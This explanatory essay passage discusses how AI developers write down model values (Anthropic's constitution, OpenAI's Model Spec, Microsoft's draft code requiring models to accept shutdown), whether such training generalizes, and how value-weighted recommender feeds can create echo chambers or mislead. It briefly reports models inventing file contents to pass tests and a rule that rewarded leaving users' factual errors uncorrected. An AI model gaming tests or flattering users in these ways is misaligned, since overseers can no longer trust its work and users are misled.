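Developers of language models can describe the values they want in words. Anthropic, for example, trains its models with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about their intended character. The company writes there that the document directly shapes Claude's behavior, but that this behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals."

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization of its guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In Schwartz's terms, human agency is close to self-direction, and care includes some caring, dependability and, because it covers following social norms, conformity. Pleasure,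 achievement and tradition are not on the list. A model that followed the list perfectly would still have values tilted relative to the public's, but readers could see the tilt and argue about it.

#### Putting human control above the task

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models and invited public comment. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

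This addresses the main risk of rewarding only task completion, but the reward can still work against the written rules. In the earlier example of the missing file, the reward for passing tests raised the rate of invented contents from 10% to 69%. If the developer first trained the model on the written rules and this cut the starting rate to 1%, the same reward would raise it to 17%, so the developer would still have to change the reward.

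Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company intends the draft to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

#### Whether the training generalizes

A list of principles is most useful if a model applies them in situations its training did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

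Training on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving the model's test scores but not its results in separate audits. One explanation is that advice and discussion give the model reasons it can use elsewhere, while near-copies of the test teach it only what to do in that test. If so, a developer who wants a model to value caring should train it on explanations of why caring matters, not just on examples of caring answers.

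Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over and others did not, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical.

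Both accounts come from one company, and neither includes a measurement of how the company's models rank Schwartz's values. Reducing misbehavior may also be easier than changing the balance between two good things, such as achievement and caring, because that balance has no single right answer to train toward.

### Echo chambers and imposed values

People who choose their own values may see fewer posts that challenge them. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues thought there was only weak evidence that recommenders create filter bubbles, but they were writing about existing recommenders, not ones that users had tuned to their own values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can raise or lower a value, for example by keeping its share of the feed within a range set by the whole population. A platform could also use bridging algorithms to find posts that express values a reader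 doesn't share but that people broadly appreciate. With either remedy, someone has to decide how much disagreement a user should see.

A more serious danger is that somebody else will set the weights. A government could order a platform to give tradition a weight of 1 and independent thought a weight of −1 for everyone. Officials would not need a list of banned topics, and users might find the change hard to notice. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that governments or platforms could use their method to force values on people.

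Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if a single powerful system claims to serve everyone's combined preferences. They would rather have many systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. Gabriel also thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, without first settling which moral theory is true.

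Voting is not always a fair way to reach such an agreement. If most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, giving every rater an equal vote will train the system to ignore it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people the harm affects most. This is also a value choice, but the company can state its reasons and others can dispute them. Microsoft's public consultation allows for some of this, but it does not oblige the company to accept what people tell it.

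Leaving every choice to users would not remove the problem. Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask what a recommender should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder and research shows that dieting videos harm such people. The platform has to choose between respecting what the person asked for by showing the videos and protecting the person's health by withholding them.

### Controls and scores that mislead

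Some people who could adjust all 19 values felt overwhelmed, while some who could adjust only a few disliked the limit. The groups' ratings of effort did not differ significantly. A simpler interface might offer four sliders, one for each of Schwartz's groups of values, but then users couldn't raise achievement without also raising dominance.

User satisfaction is a poor test of such controls. Stray, Halevy and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice large effects of working controls. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used blind comparisons, which are more informative because people can't pass them just by feeling in control.

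The value scores are also a proxy, and they can have their own tilt. If a user gives caring, dependability and universal concern a weight of 1 each, a post that scores 3 on all three gets a total of 9, while a post that scores 6 on caring and zero on the others gets 6. The feed will therefore favor posts that touch on several related values over posts that express one strongly. Sorting by the total also favors posts that the language model has scored too high. If a platform adopted the method widely, authors would learn which phrases score well, much as they have learned what draws replies.

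Written rules for chatbots carry a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a rule that was meant to promote social harmony but rewarded answers that left users' factual errors uncorrected.

Part of the old tilt can also survive. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could only re-rank posts that X had already selected for the For You feed. If X had filtered out most posts about caring, raising the weight on caring would move the remaining ones up but could not bring the others back. The weights would have much more influence if a platform applied them earlier, when it picks posts from its full supply. Companies would probably combine the value scores with engagement, though, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that engagement often dominates decisions about what to launch.

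A company that makes such a change should audit the new feed with human labels or a different language model. If the same model ranks and checks the posts, the feed will appear to express the chosen values even where the model has scored posts wrongly.
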